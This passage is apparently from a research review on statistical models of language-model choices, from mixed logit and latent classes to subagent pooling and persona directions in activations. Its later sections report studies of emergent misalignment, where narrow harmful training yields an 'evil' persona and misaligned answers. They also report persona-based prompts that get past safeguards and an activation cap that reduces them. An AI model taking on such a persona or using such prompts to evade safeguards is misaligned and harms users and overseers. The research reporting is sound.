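Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the same method for seven language models and four kinds of outcome, including policies and lives saved in different countries. Across the 28 fits, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889, but they did not predict effort. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who did not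 know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the judges could detect better work.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave language models 240 choices between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and four other attributes, and estimated a plain logit for each language model. They rejected mixed logit as "not conceptually warranted", arguing that one language model with one prompt is not a population and that its varying answers are sampling noise.

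I think they are right that there is no population, but the reference to sampling noise is odd. They ran the models at temperature 0, which always selects the most probable answer, so there should be almost none. The noise in their logit model mostly represents what the linear utility leaves out, such as a view mattering more on a high floor. Random weights could help approximate these omitted effects, which is the second of McFadden and Train's two interpretations of mixed logit.

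In their own results, the estimated willingness to pay rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying or listed expensive past choices, and fell when it described a student on a budget. A travel assistant that serves many users therefore acts on many sets of preference weights, and a mixed logit could describe how these vary across prompts.

### Several classes in one model

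*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven language models with publicly available weights on four tasks of 50 items each. In two tasks, the models gave opinions on which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, a dilemma from the Moral Machine experiment. In the other two, which had correct answers, they judged which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task under four prompt wordings and in both orders, repeating each comparison several times.

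They first tested for strong stochastic transitivity. For every triple of items, they measured how far the rate for the outer pair fell short of the larger of the other two rates, and averaged these shortfalls. To see how much sampling noise alone would produce, they fitted one increasing curve relating a pair's win rate to the difference between the two items' overall win rates, then simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The observed shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations in nearly every case, and remained so when they analysed each wording and order separately. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

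The test is good evidence against plain logit and any other model with one score per item and a common noise curve. When Chawla and colleagues say that it excludes all random utility models, they mean only models with independent, identically distributed noise. Mixed logits with discrete or continuous weights are random utility models in the wider sense, and they often violate the strong form. The model of Mazeika and colleagues can also violate it, although Chawla and colleagues list that model among those the test rules out.

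They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models with up to five classes. Each class k has a share πₖ, a score θᵢₖ for every item, and a probability αₖ of answering by tossing a coin:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) Λ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)]

Λ is the logistic curve, as before. The coin toss allows for answers in which a language model writes that it is picking at random. Chawla and colleagues summarise the shares as an effective number of classes, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ), which is 2 for two equal classes. For human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, the shares were 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives about 2.6.

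| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

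(An asterisk marks a fit in which the estimation did not converge well.)

Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra classes were just fitting noise by splitting the pairs into five groups and predicting the win rates in each group from the other four. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat both single-class models, the one with coin tosses and the one without. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine.

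They also simulated choices from the mixture model itself to see whether the fitting procedure could recover the classes. With one class, the estimated scores were almost exactly right. With five, the estimated scores still had a correlation of 0.95 with the true scores, but the procedure was less accurate for the smaller classes and underestimated the share of coin tosses. It failed when coin tosses dominated or when many classes had similar scores.

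### The parliament of thoughts

In Chawla and colleagues' "parliament of thoughts" interpretation, a language model may contain several coherent points of view, one of which determines each answer. These could arise because the model learns from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and companies then adjust it using the judgements of many people who may also disagree. Pooling answers from different points of view produces cycles for the same reason that voting does.

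The Moral Machine results are the best evidence for this view. The largest human class protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Gemma 4's single ranking is similar, with a rank correlation of 0.68. A smaller human class reverses this and protects doctors and executives, so pooling the human answers hides a real moral disagreement. Some pairs of language models also have classes that agree even though their overall rankings do not, as one might expect if models learned some of the same viewpoints from similar text. Some of the models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so one of them could start from the victims' vulnerability on one occasion and from who was crossing legally on another, and choose accordingly each time.

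This reading would also matter to users, because someone who asks once gets one answer and could not tell from a pooled ranking which viewpoint that answer came from.

Chawla and colleagues state that the choices can be explained "as if" several orderings had generated them. They say this explanation implies nothing about mechanism, and they do not claim to have found such viewpoints inside the models. They say the classes still need independent validation, for example from the text of the models' reasoning or from the models' internal activity.

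### What win counts can show

Even the "as if" claim goes further than the data. Chawla and colleagues estimate their model by Bayesian methods, and the choices enter it only through aᵢⱼ, the number of times item i beat item j:

likelihood ∝ Πᵢ≠ⱼ P(i over j)^aᵢⱼ

The model draws a new class for every comparison, and each comparison comes from a separate call, so any draw would affect only one choice. The evidence for a class is that one draw affects many choices, but no two choices in these data could share a draw.

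For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Three equally common classes with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB could produce these rates. If each class decided 40% of comparisons by coin toss, it would follow its ranking 80% of the time, and the rate for each pair would be (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.6. The effective number of classes would be 3. But a chooser with no classes could produce the same rates if the utility of each item depended on what it is compared with, so that the utility gap was 0.4 in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A. Both accounts give the same win counts, however many comparisons we collect.

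Cross-validation does not settle this, because it holds out pairs. The mixture's success is evidence that the win rates have a structure one ranking misses, and that this structure carries over from some pairs to others. Several kinds of model could capture it. The obvious candidate is a continuous one, in which the score of item i is

μᵢ + λᵢ·z

where z is a pair of normal variables drawn afresh for each comparison, and λᵢ says how strongly item i responds to each. With 50 items this model has about 150 parameters, compared with about 250 for five classes. For the Moral Machine, z could even be replaced by random weights on recorded attributes such as age and lawful crossing. Normal variables could not produce the cycle in GPT-OSS's answers, but a skewed distribution might. Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with a single ranking, so their results favour several classes over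 one and say nothing about classes against a continuous spread.

They acknowledge the closely related problem that their data cannot separate several classes from correlated noise. For example, if the scores of all doctors rise and fall together, the answers can violate strong transitivity even if there are no classes, as they can in nested logit.

The simulations have the same limitation. Every simulated population consisted of classes, so we do not know how many classes the procedure would report for a population that varied smoothly. The largest counts in the table, 4.89, 4.86 and 4.48, are close to the maximum of five, so a higher limit might well have produced more classes. The 95% interval for the count of 4.89 runs from 4.86 to 4.91, but it assumes that there are at most five classes and no other kind of variation.

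The number of classes correlates only weakly with the size of the transitivity violations, at about 0.3 over the 27 combinations of model and task with both figures. If classes caused the violations, models with more classes should generally have larger ones. On half-lives, OLMo 3's average shortfall was 0.077 above what one ranking predicts, but the mixture found only one class. DeepSeek-R1's was only 0.021 above, with about four classes. A single class always satisfies strong transitivity, so something else must cause the violations where the mixture found one class, and it may contribute to the others.

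The factual tasks give further reason to doubt that classes represent values. OLMo 3 has twice as many classes for city populations as for moral dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1's answers about cities split into classes that rank Denver third among the 50 cities and a larger class that ranks it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral task. Their term is sensible for the Denver result, but the distinction is based on the subject of the questions, since the statistical evidence is the same in both tasks. Confusion about how to compare an executive with a pregnant woman could produce classes as easily as confusion about Denver.

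### Where a hidden draw could take place

At least some of the variation in human answers comes from differences between the people who gave them. To explain variation in a language model's answers, we have to identify what could differ from one call to the next.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set out what happens when the answer is a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. The network reads the prompt and computes one score for every possible token. The probability of token i is

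exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is its score and τ is the temperature. This is the logit formula, with τ as the scale of the extreme-value noise. With people, the utilities are hidden and the extreme-value noise is an assumption. Here the researcher can read the utilities from an open-weight model, and the noise has the logit form by construction.

The network also computes the same scores and probabilities each time we send it the same prompt, apart from tiny numerical differences, so repeated answers vary because of the final sampling. We could write a probability of 0.6 as an average over three or thirty classes, but the network never draws a class. For one-token answers, any hidden draw must therefore be in the prompt, including any earlier conversation it contains. If the model reasons before it answers, the draw can also be in the sampled reasoning.

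This matters for Qwen 2.5 14B, which answers without a reasoning step and yet has 4.48 effective classes on half-lives. Apart from any freedom in how it formats the answer, its rate for each pair is an average of eight fixed probabilities, one for each combination of wording and order. The researchers chose those combinations themselves. Since transitivity also fails within each of the eight, the likelier explanation is that the utility gap between two isotopes depends on the pair, as in the example with gaps of 0.4. (The published procedure also draws the two letters that label the options once per pair, so a bias towards certain letters could add to the effect.)

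Buchanan and Foster found direct evidence that utility gaps depend on the menu. They asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and used a fresh session for every question. Rankings were mostly consistent, with 86% to 100% of the tested triples transitive. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others often changed the odds between the original two. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to odds that change by a factor of about 15. Hidden classes cannot explain such a change when the model answers a fixed prompt with one token.

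Gemma 4 31B is also in Chawla and colleagues' study, where three of its four tasks needed only one class. A language model can therefore appear to have a single stable ranking in one test while the strength of its preferences changes with the menu in another.

Other studies have measured how much of the variation in language-model behaviour comes from the prompt and how much from the individual call, and the answer depends on the task:

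- *Stable Personas* (2026) gave language models personas with different levels of ADHD symptoms and had them complete the same questionnaire in many separate conversations. The assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variance in self-reported scores, and differences between identical conversations for about 7%. The personas were designed to be far apart, which makes the first figure large.
- *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) used a language model to drive the cars in a traffic simulation and asked whether each car had its own lasting style. Variation from call to call was between 1.0 and 4.8 times as large as variation between cars, so most of the apparent variety among drivers was redrawn at every decision.
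- Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, repeatedly asked nine models to write out probabilities for a traveller's choice among 300 airports. The most probable destinations settled quickly under repetition. Which model they asked made more difference than how they worded the prompt.

None of these studies found lasting differences between calls, other than differences written into the prompt. However, their measures were coarse and could have missed small groups of unusual conversations.

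In many applications the researcher creates the units. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) gives a language model the profile of a real survey respondent and then presents choices one at a time. Each profile is a unit, so a mixture fitted to such choices would largely describe how the researcher varied the profiles.

The parliament reading remains most plausible for models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1. Their reasoning varies from call to call and could commit them to a point of view. Single comparisons cannot show whether the same point of view would carry over to other questions.

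### The missing experiment

To find out whether language models have anything like persistent classes, researchers would need many choices from the same conversation. They could hold 500 conversations of 100 hotel choices each, all from the same prompt, and fit a single utility, a latent class model and a random-coefficient model to 400 of them. Each model would then predict choices in the other 100 conversations, both without seeing any of those choices and after seeing the first half of each conversation. Researchers could follow Hess and van Cranenburgh's comparison of human travellers, but should not choose the number of classes using the full sample, as that study did, because this lets the held-out data influence the choice. The menus should follow the principles described earlier for telling classes from continuous variation.

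No preprint published by early December 2026 appears to report this experiment. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) come closest in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had language models play three games about shared resources and protecting the environment, and observed a series of decisions in each run. Their model combines one utility function with several kinds of imperfect choice, including a tendency to repeat the last action and occasional lapses. It predicted held-out games better than simpler versions did, and a model fitted to one game helped to predict the others. They used prompts to assign 24 preference profiles and fitted utilities to describe them, but did not examine whether runs with the same prompt fall into classes or vary smoothly.

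Even short conversations could help distinguish classes from independent answers. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If three classes produce these rates and a class lasts for the whole conversation, a language model that answers all three questions will complete that cycle in 12.8% of conversations, compared with 21.6% if there are no classes and the answers are independent. When all eight possible combinations of answers are used, about 95 conversations would be enough for an expected log-likelihood difference of 5 nats.

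In practice the answers would not be independent, because the model's earlier choices are part of its input. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles that language models state with the ones they act on, kept related questions in separate sessions because the models often adjusted their answers to be consistent with earlier ones in the same session.

Carry-over of this kind can look exactly like persistent preferences. Suppose a language model is asked repeatedly in one conversation to choose between A and B, and it picks A with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of times it has already answered and k is how often it picked A. Its first three answers are all A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The probability is the same if the model instead has a fixed chance of picking A within each conversation, and that chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across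 conversations. Both processes give every other sequence the same probability too, so even unlimited transcripts could not distinguish them.

Researchers can edit the transcript to test whether a model's consistency comes from its earlier answers. If they reverse some of those answers and the model's next choices change accordingly, the consistency comes from the transcript. For a model that answers without reasoning, it must come from the transcript, since nothing else carries over from one question to the next. Classes might still be a useful description, because a strong tendency towards consistency could lead conversations to settle into a few self-reinforcing patterns, whereas a weaker one would leave them spread out.

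Language models also allow a more direct measurement than any survey of people. After 50 choices, a researcher can copy the conversation 20 times, put a different test question to each copy, and read the probabilities of the two answers. Because the copies are separate, one test question cannot affect the answer to another. The probabilities also contain far more information than the choices. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes a model whose probability of choosing Pampers nappies over Huggies rises from 0.01 to 0.49. Huggies is still its most likely choice, although the two brands are now almost equally likely.

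From the 20 log-odds, the researcher could estimate each conversation's weights without the sampling noise that affects estimates for people. A plot of these weights for 500 conversations would show fairly directly whether they form clusters. This works for open-weight models and for commercial ones that return token probabilities.

A reasoning model needs a slightly different version of the test, because its reasoning has usually settled the answer before it gives one. The researcher could take the opening of the model's reasoning about one dilemma, before it reaches a conclusion, and place it in front of other dilemmas. If openings that stress vulnerability shift the answers across many dilemmas in the way a fitted class predicts, that would support the parliament reading. If each opening affects only the dilemma it came from, the classes would merely summarize unrelated variation.

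The method also needs testing on conversations where the researcher knows whether preferences fall into classes or vary continuously. Reusens and colleagues' business traveller and student would give two true classes. To create continuous variation, the prompts could state nightly budgets drawn from a smooth range. The researcher would hide the prompts from the analysis and check whether it selects the class model in the first case and the random-coefficient model in the second. If it found three classes of traveller in the second case, there would be little reason to trust its class counts for ordinary conversations.

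## From statistical classes to subagents

Even if experiments like these revealed the exact shape of G for a language model, the number of subagents in the model would still be unknown. Two subagents can produce a G with a single point, and one agent can produce a G with two points.

### Two ways to combine subagents

A system with several subagents needs a rule to turn their preferences into one choice. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) compares two such rules. It represents each subagent by its probability of choosing each option if it acted alone. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of these probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each subagent's probability for an option to the power of that subagent's pooling weight, multiplies the results for each option, and rescales the products so that they add up to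 one across all options.

Let the subagents be two logit choosers with utilities u₁ and u₂ and pooling weights w and 1 − w. Linear pooling gives

P(i) = w × exp(u₁(i))/Z₁ + (1 − w) × exp(u₂(i))/Z₂

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the sums of the exponentials over the menu. This is the formula for a latent class model with two classes. Lee and colleagues compare it to a random dictatorship, since it describes a system that draws one subagent and lets it make the whole decision.

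Logarithmic pooling gives

P(i) ∝ [exp(u₁(i))/Z₁]ʷ × [exp(u₂(i))/Z₂]¹⁻ʷ ∝ exp(w·u₁(i) + (1 − w)·u₂(i))

Z₁ and Z₂ are the same for every option, so they cancel in the rescaling. The result is a plain logit whose utility is the weighted sum of the two utilities. If the subagents have preference weights β₁ and β₂, the pooled logit has weights wβ₁ + (1 − w)β₂, and G is a single point.

Suppose a commuter chooses between a taxi, a train and a bus. The taxi scores 3 for speed and 0 for cheapness, the train scores 2 for both, and the bus scores 0 for speed and 3 for cheapness. The first subagent's utility is the speed score, and the second's is the cheapness score. Choosing alone, the first would take the taxi with probability 0.71 and the train with probability 0.26. The second would take the bus with probability 0.71 and the train with probability 0.26. The table shows what happens when they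 have equal influence on average.

| How the subagents combine | Taxi | Train | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Logarithmic pooling, equal weights | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Logarithmic pooling, w spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The train is no subagent's favourite, so it is the least likely choice under linear pooling, where one subagent decides alone. It is the most likely choice under logarithmic pooling with fixed weights, because it has the highest average utility. Removing the bus lowers the odds of choosing the taxi over the train from 1.43 to 0.74 under linear pooling, but leaves them at 0.61 under logarithmic pooling. A test for independence from irrelevant alternatives would therefore detect subagents that take turns, as in linear pooling, but not subagents that compromise through logarithmic pooling with fixed weights.

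Lee and colleagues favour logarithmic pooling, partly because it can leave every subagent better off by its own standards when there are at least three options, which linear pooling cannot do. This suggests why a coalition might be stable, but it isn't evidence that networks contain one. They also point out that many neural networks add up scores in their last layer before turning them into probabilities, which is logarithmic pooling. If a language model answers with one token, any subagents that contributed separate scores to the answer would therefore look like a single logit model.

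### Different subagents behind the same choices

In the example with equal logarithmic weights, the pooled utilities are 1.5 for the taxi, 2 for the train and 1.5 for the bus. Adding any three numbers to these utilities gives one subagent, and subtracting the same numbers gives another. Pooling the two with equal weights returns the original utilities. The numbers 1.5, 0 and −1.5 give the speed and cheapness subagents, while 0, 1 and 0 give one subagent that likes the train most and another that likes it least. When pooled, both pairs make the same choices on every menu as a single agent with the original utilities and no subagents.

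Lee and colleagues prove that if every option has a positive probability, the choice probabilities can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents. Each subagent can itself be a pool of further subagents. Choices alone therefore cannot determine how many logarithmically pooled subagents there are. Under linear pooling, however, varied menus can identify a finite number of logit classes, given the conditions described earlier.

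The balance between two subagents may also change from one occasion to the next, which moves the commuter's preference weights along the straight line between β₁ and β₂. If w is spread evenly from 0 to 1, G is continuous and a random-coefficient model is correct, even though there are only two subagents. If w is usually close to 0 or 1, G has a peak near each end of the line. If w stays between 0.4 and 0.6, G covers only a short stretch of the line, and neither end of that stretch matches the weights of a subagent.

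The weights of a single agent whose consistency varies also lie on a line, so a G that lies along a line does not prove that there are two subagents either.

### One agent with two classes

The opposite mistake is to infer two agents from two clean classes. Suppose a commuter has a meeting on half of all mornings. Each dollar has a weight of −0.25 every day, but each minute has a weight of −0.3 on meeting days and −0.05 on other days. If the car saves 20 minutes and costs $4 more than the bus, the commuter drives with probability 0.993 before a meeting and 0.5 otherwise. For an analyst who doesn't know which days have meetings, G has two points, each with probability 0.5. But both points describe the same commuter, who wants to reach meetings on time and otherwise to save money.

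Similarly, a single aim of serving the user could explain why language models paid more for hotel rooms when acting for a business traveller than for a student.

Recording the context would explain when the classes occur but not how many agents there are, since two subagents could also take turns according to the diary. The analyst would learn more by asking for a choice in one context that takes effect in the other. For example, on a morning without a meeting, the analyst could offer the commuter the car for a meeting the next day. A commuter with one set of goals would accept with probability 0.993, while a thrifty subagent that controlled free days and applied its own weights to every trip would accept with probability 0.5.

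### What a subagent claim adds

Calling a fitted class a subagent implies several claims that fitting a mixture model does not test. The class's preferences should be stable across tasks, so that a class found in hotel choices also predicts choices between flights. They should persist over time, at least for a conversation. Something in the system should cause these preferences, and it should be separable from the causes of the other classes' preferences. Changing that cause should alter choices in the way the class predicts.

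An intervention can distinguish between two accounts of the subagents that predict the same choices. Suppose a researcher could silence the cheapness subagent in the pooled example and leave the speed subagent's contribution unchanged. The taxi's probability would double from 0.27 to 0.55. If the subagents were instead the pair that disagree only about the train, silencing the one that likes it less would raise the train's probability from 0.45 to 0.51 and leave the taxi and the bus equally likely.

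The prediction has to be specific, because almost any large change to a network affects its choices. A fair test also compares the intervention with random changes of the same size. Lee and colleagues' theory does not supply such a test, and they say its components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model.

### Agents as predictive descriptions

Some philosophers would not require a separable internal cause. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes interpretationism, a view it attributes to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, on which to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense given them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a version by Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when its actions are predictable enough from the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. We treat other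 people in a similar way, inferring their preferences without inspecting their brains.

On this view, a mixture that predicts much better than a single utility is evidence of several sets of desires, but a good mixture fit does not always reveal subagents. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), interpretationists look for coherent and relatively simple sets of beliefs and desires that predict well, without dividing the system too finely. One set of goals that depends on the diary predicts the commuter's choices as well as two subagents do, so the commuter is one agent. A system with fixed logarithmic weights is also one agent, because dividing it does not improve prediction. If a few classes and a continuous spread predicted equally well everywhere, an interpretationist could say that there is no further fact about which is correct.

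Interpretationists give up the internal criteria, but they still need the predictions to hold in new circumstances. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats this as the test of whether attributing beliefs to a language model is useful. The classes that Chawla and colleagues fitted predicted held-out pairs from the same task. A class that protects children in a traffic dilemma might not favour them in a hospital's budget. Until somebody checks, the fit is modest support for subagents, even on the interpretationist view.

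### Persona directions in model activations

The closest research on internal causes concerns personas, the characters that a language model can play. When the model processes text, it represents each token by a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for directions along which the activations differ between personas. They can then add a multiple of a direction to the activations, which is called steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

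Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models play 275 roles. Between 4 and 19 directions in a model's activations accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts, to roles like the default assistant, such as consultants. The ordering of roles along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. In two of the models, limiting how far activations could move from the assistant end cut harmful responses to prompts that used a persona to get around safeguards by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on tests of ability.

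Other studies concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces this partly to an internal feature that seems to represent a whole character with consistent traits. Such a feature is closer to a subagent than a direction for one trait is. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that the three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B each produced a distinct form of misalignment, so there may be no single bad character.

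*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the kind of intervention needed to support a claim about subagents. Before any harmful training, Nadaf contrasted reckless and cautious speakers to find a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model. Blocking these directions throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them more strongly to the original model produced more misaligned answers, up to 45.4%. These results are strong evidence that the directions cause misaligned answers in this model, but weaker evidence of a separable subagent, because blocking the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow task.

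Personas can share an internal cause of their choices even when their preferences are negatively correlated. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to Gemma 3 27B's choices between tasks and trained a probe, a weighted sum of activations, to predict them. An evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.146 with the default assistant's, but the probe, trained only on the assistant, predicted them with a correlation of 0.243. Steering activations along the probe's direction moved the probability of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95, on average across six personas.

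A latent class model could put the assistant and the evil persona in separate classes, each with stable preferences, but the same direction would help drive the choices of both. The sharing is only partial, because the probes were biased towards the persona they were trained on. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences behind all the personas and found no clear sign of one.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for separable parts more directly by keeping only the connections that mattered most for each personality type. For opposed types, such as introverts and extraverts, these connections differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average, and some types merged with neighbouring ones. The method selects a subnetwork for any set of example texts, so finding one for a persona does not show that the persona was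 already a distinct unit.

### Stability and persistence of personas

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how changing one attribute of a persona, such as its tolerance for risk, shifts a model's answers. It then fitted multipliers that describe how training changes these shifts. In OLMo-3, separate multipliers for each attribute and kind of question predicted answers to new questions better than one shared multiplier did. When the prompts were reworded, however, newly fitted multipliers predicted answers better than the old ones in all six models tested, even after the old ones were rescaled. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or the country it mentioned, often reduced accuracy less. A class fitted to one wording could likewise predict well within a study but fail outside it.

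Personas do not reliably last through long sequences of decisions either. In *THEATRON* (2026), four language models made 360 sequences of decisions about Apple and Tesla shares. Changing the persona in the prompt changed their decisions, but repeated runs with the same persona sometimes produced very different returns.

In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in how close the next response was to the assistant end of the axis. This looks more like one agent responding to its context than a subagent keeping control, although each user message also depends on the conversation so far.

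Beckmann and Butlin found one way a persona carries over between responses. In a conversation where Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being, they edited the activations the model had stored while writing its earlier responses, but left the text unchanged. They then asked who it was ten times. The unedited model called itself a ghost in the machine every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model. On twelve other questions, the edit lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (assistant) to 9 (conscious being). The result is preliminary, but it suggests that the persona's persistence has an internal cause that researchers can change. The model computes the stored activations from the transcript, so they are one route by which earlier answers influence later ones.

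### Graded variation and separate modes

Personas in a space with few dimensions may form separate clusters or vary smoothly. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) mapped about 2,000 personas in three models and estimated that they occupy a curved space of 15 to 23 dimensions. Steering along paths that follow the curve produced usable personas between the known ones, which is evidence of graded variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, for pairs whose curved and straight paths differed most, the intermediate personas scored 0.72 for consistency on the curved path and 0.58 on the straight one.

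Xu and colleagues also found that professional roles form dense clusters, while fictional characters are in isolated neighbourhoods. This is weaker evidence of separate modes, because the researchers chose the personas, and a list with more teachers will produce a denser cluster of teachers. Researchers would have to sample ordinary conversations to find out which personas a model adopts by itself.

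Beckmann and Butlin argue that some regions of persona space are basins of attraction, which a model tends to enter and is hard to dislodge from. Their candidates are the assistant, the evil persona of emergent misalignment, and a persona that claims to be conscious. For the evil persona, they cite findings that different kinds of harmful training shift models in similar directions, and that a model that has turned evil during a conversation is hard to bring back. They call the evidence partial. In the conversation that led to claims of consciousness, the activations moved steadily away from the assistant end, without a sudden jump.

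Gradual internal change can still produce abrupt changes in behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a language model as weighing up whether a persona applies:

log-odds of the persona = starting level + effect of steering + evidence from the prompt

The probability of an answer that fits the persona is a logistic function of this sum. As researchers add examples to the prompt or steer harder, the log-odds rise gradually, but the probability stays near zero, climbs quickly and then levels off. For five personas in Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions at steering strengths not used to fit it had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula assumes that the persona either applies or does not, so its accuracy is not evidence that these are the only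 two possibilities.

The logistic curve can also make a smooth population look divided. Suppose the log-odds of a persona are normally distributed across conversations, with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. In about two thirds of conversations, the model then acts like the persona either less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. A histogram of those percentages would show two groups, even though the log-odds have a single peak.

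The evidence therefore supports both graded variation inside these models and switch-like behaviour. A few regions may also be hard for a model to leave. The assistant is the most plausible example, because developers train models to stay in that role.

### Checking fitted classes against activations

Gilg and colleagues' method could help validate fitted classes. Researchers would fit a mixture to choices from many conversations and estimate each conversation's preference weights. They would then train a probe to predict those weights from activations, and test it on new conversations and a different task. The conversations must differ in their text or sampled reasoning, or their activations will barely differ. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on a separate model that only encodes text, to check whether the tasks' content could explain their results. A similar check would show whether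 the probe for classes merely detects topics.

Next, the researchers could steer conversations from one class towards the other in small steps. If the classes have a real internal cause, this steering should change the answers to new dilemmas in the way the second class's weights predict, while steering in random directions should not. If intermediate steps produce stable, intermediate trade-offs, that would be evidence for a continuous spread of preferences rather than discrete classes.

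The researchers could test for separate modes by steering for several turns, then stopping and asking new questions. They would keep the written answers fixed during steering so that the transcripts are identical. If there are two basins, the effect of weak steering should fade, while strong steering should leave the conversation in the other class. If preferences vary smoothly without basins, the lasting effect should grow gradually with the strength of the steering.
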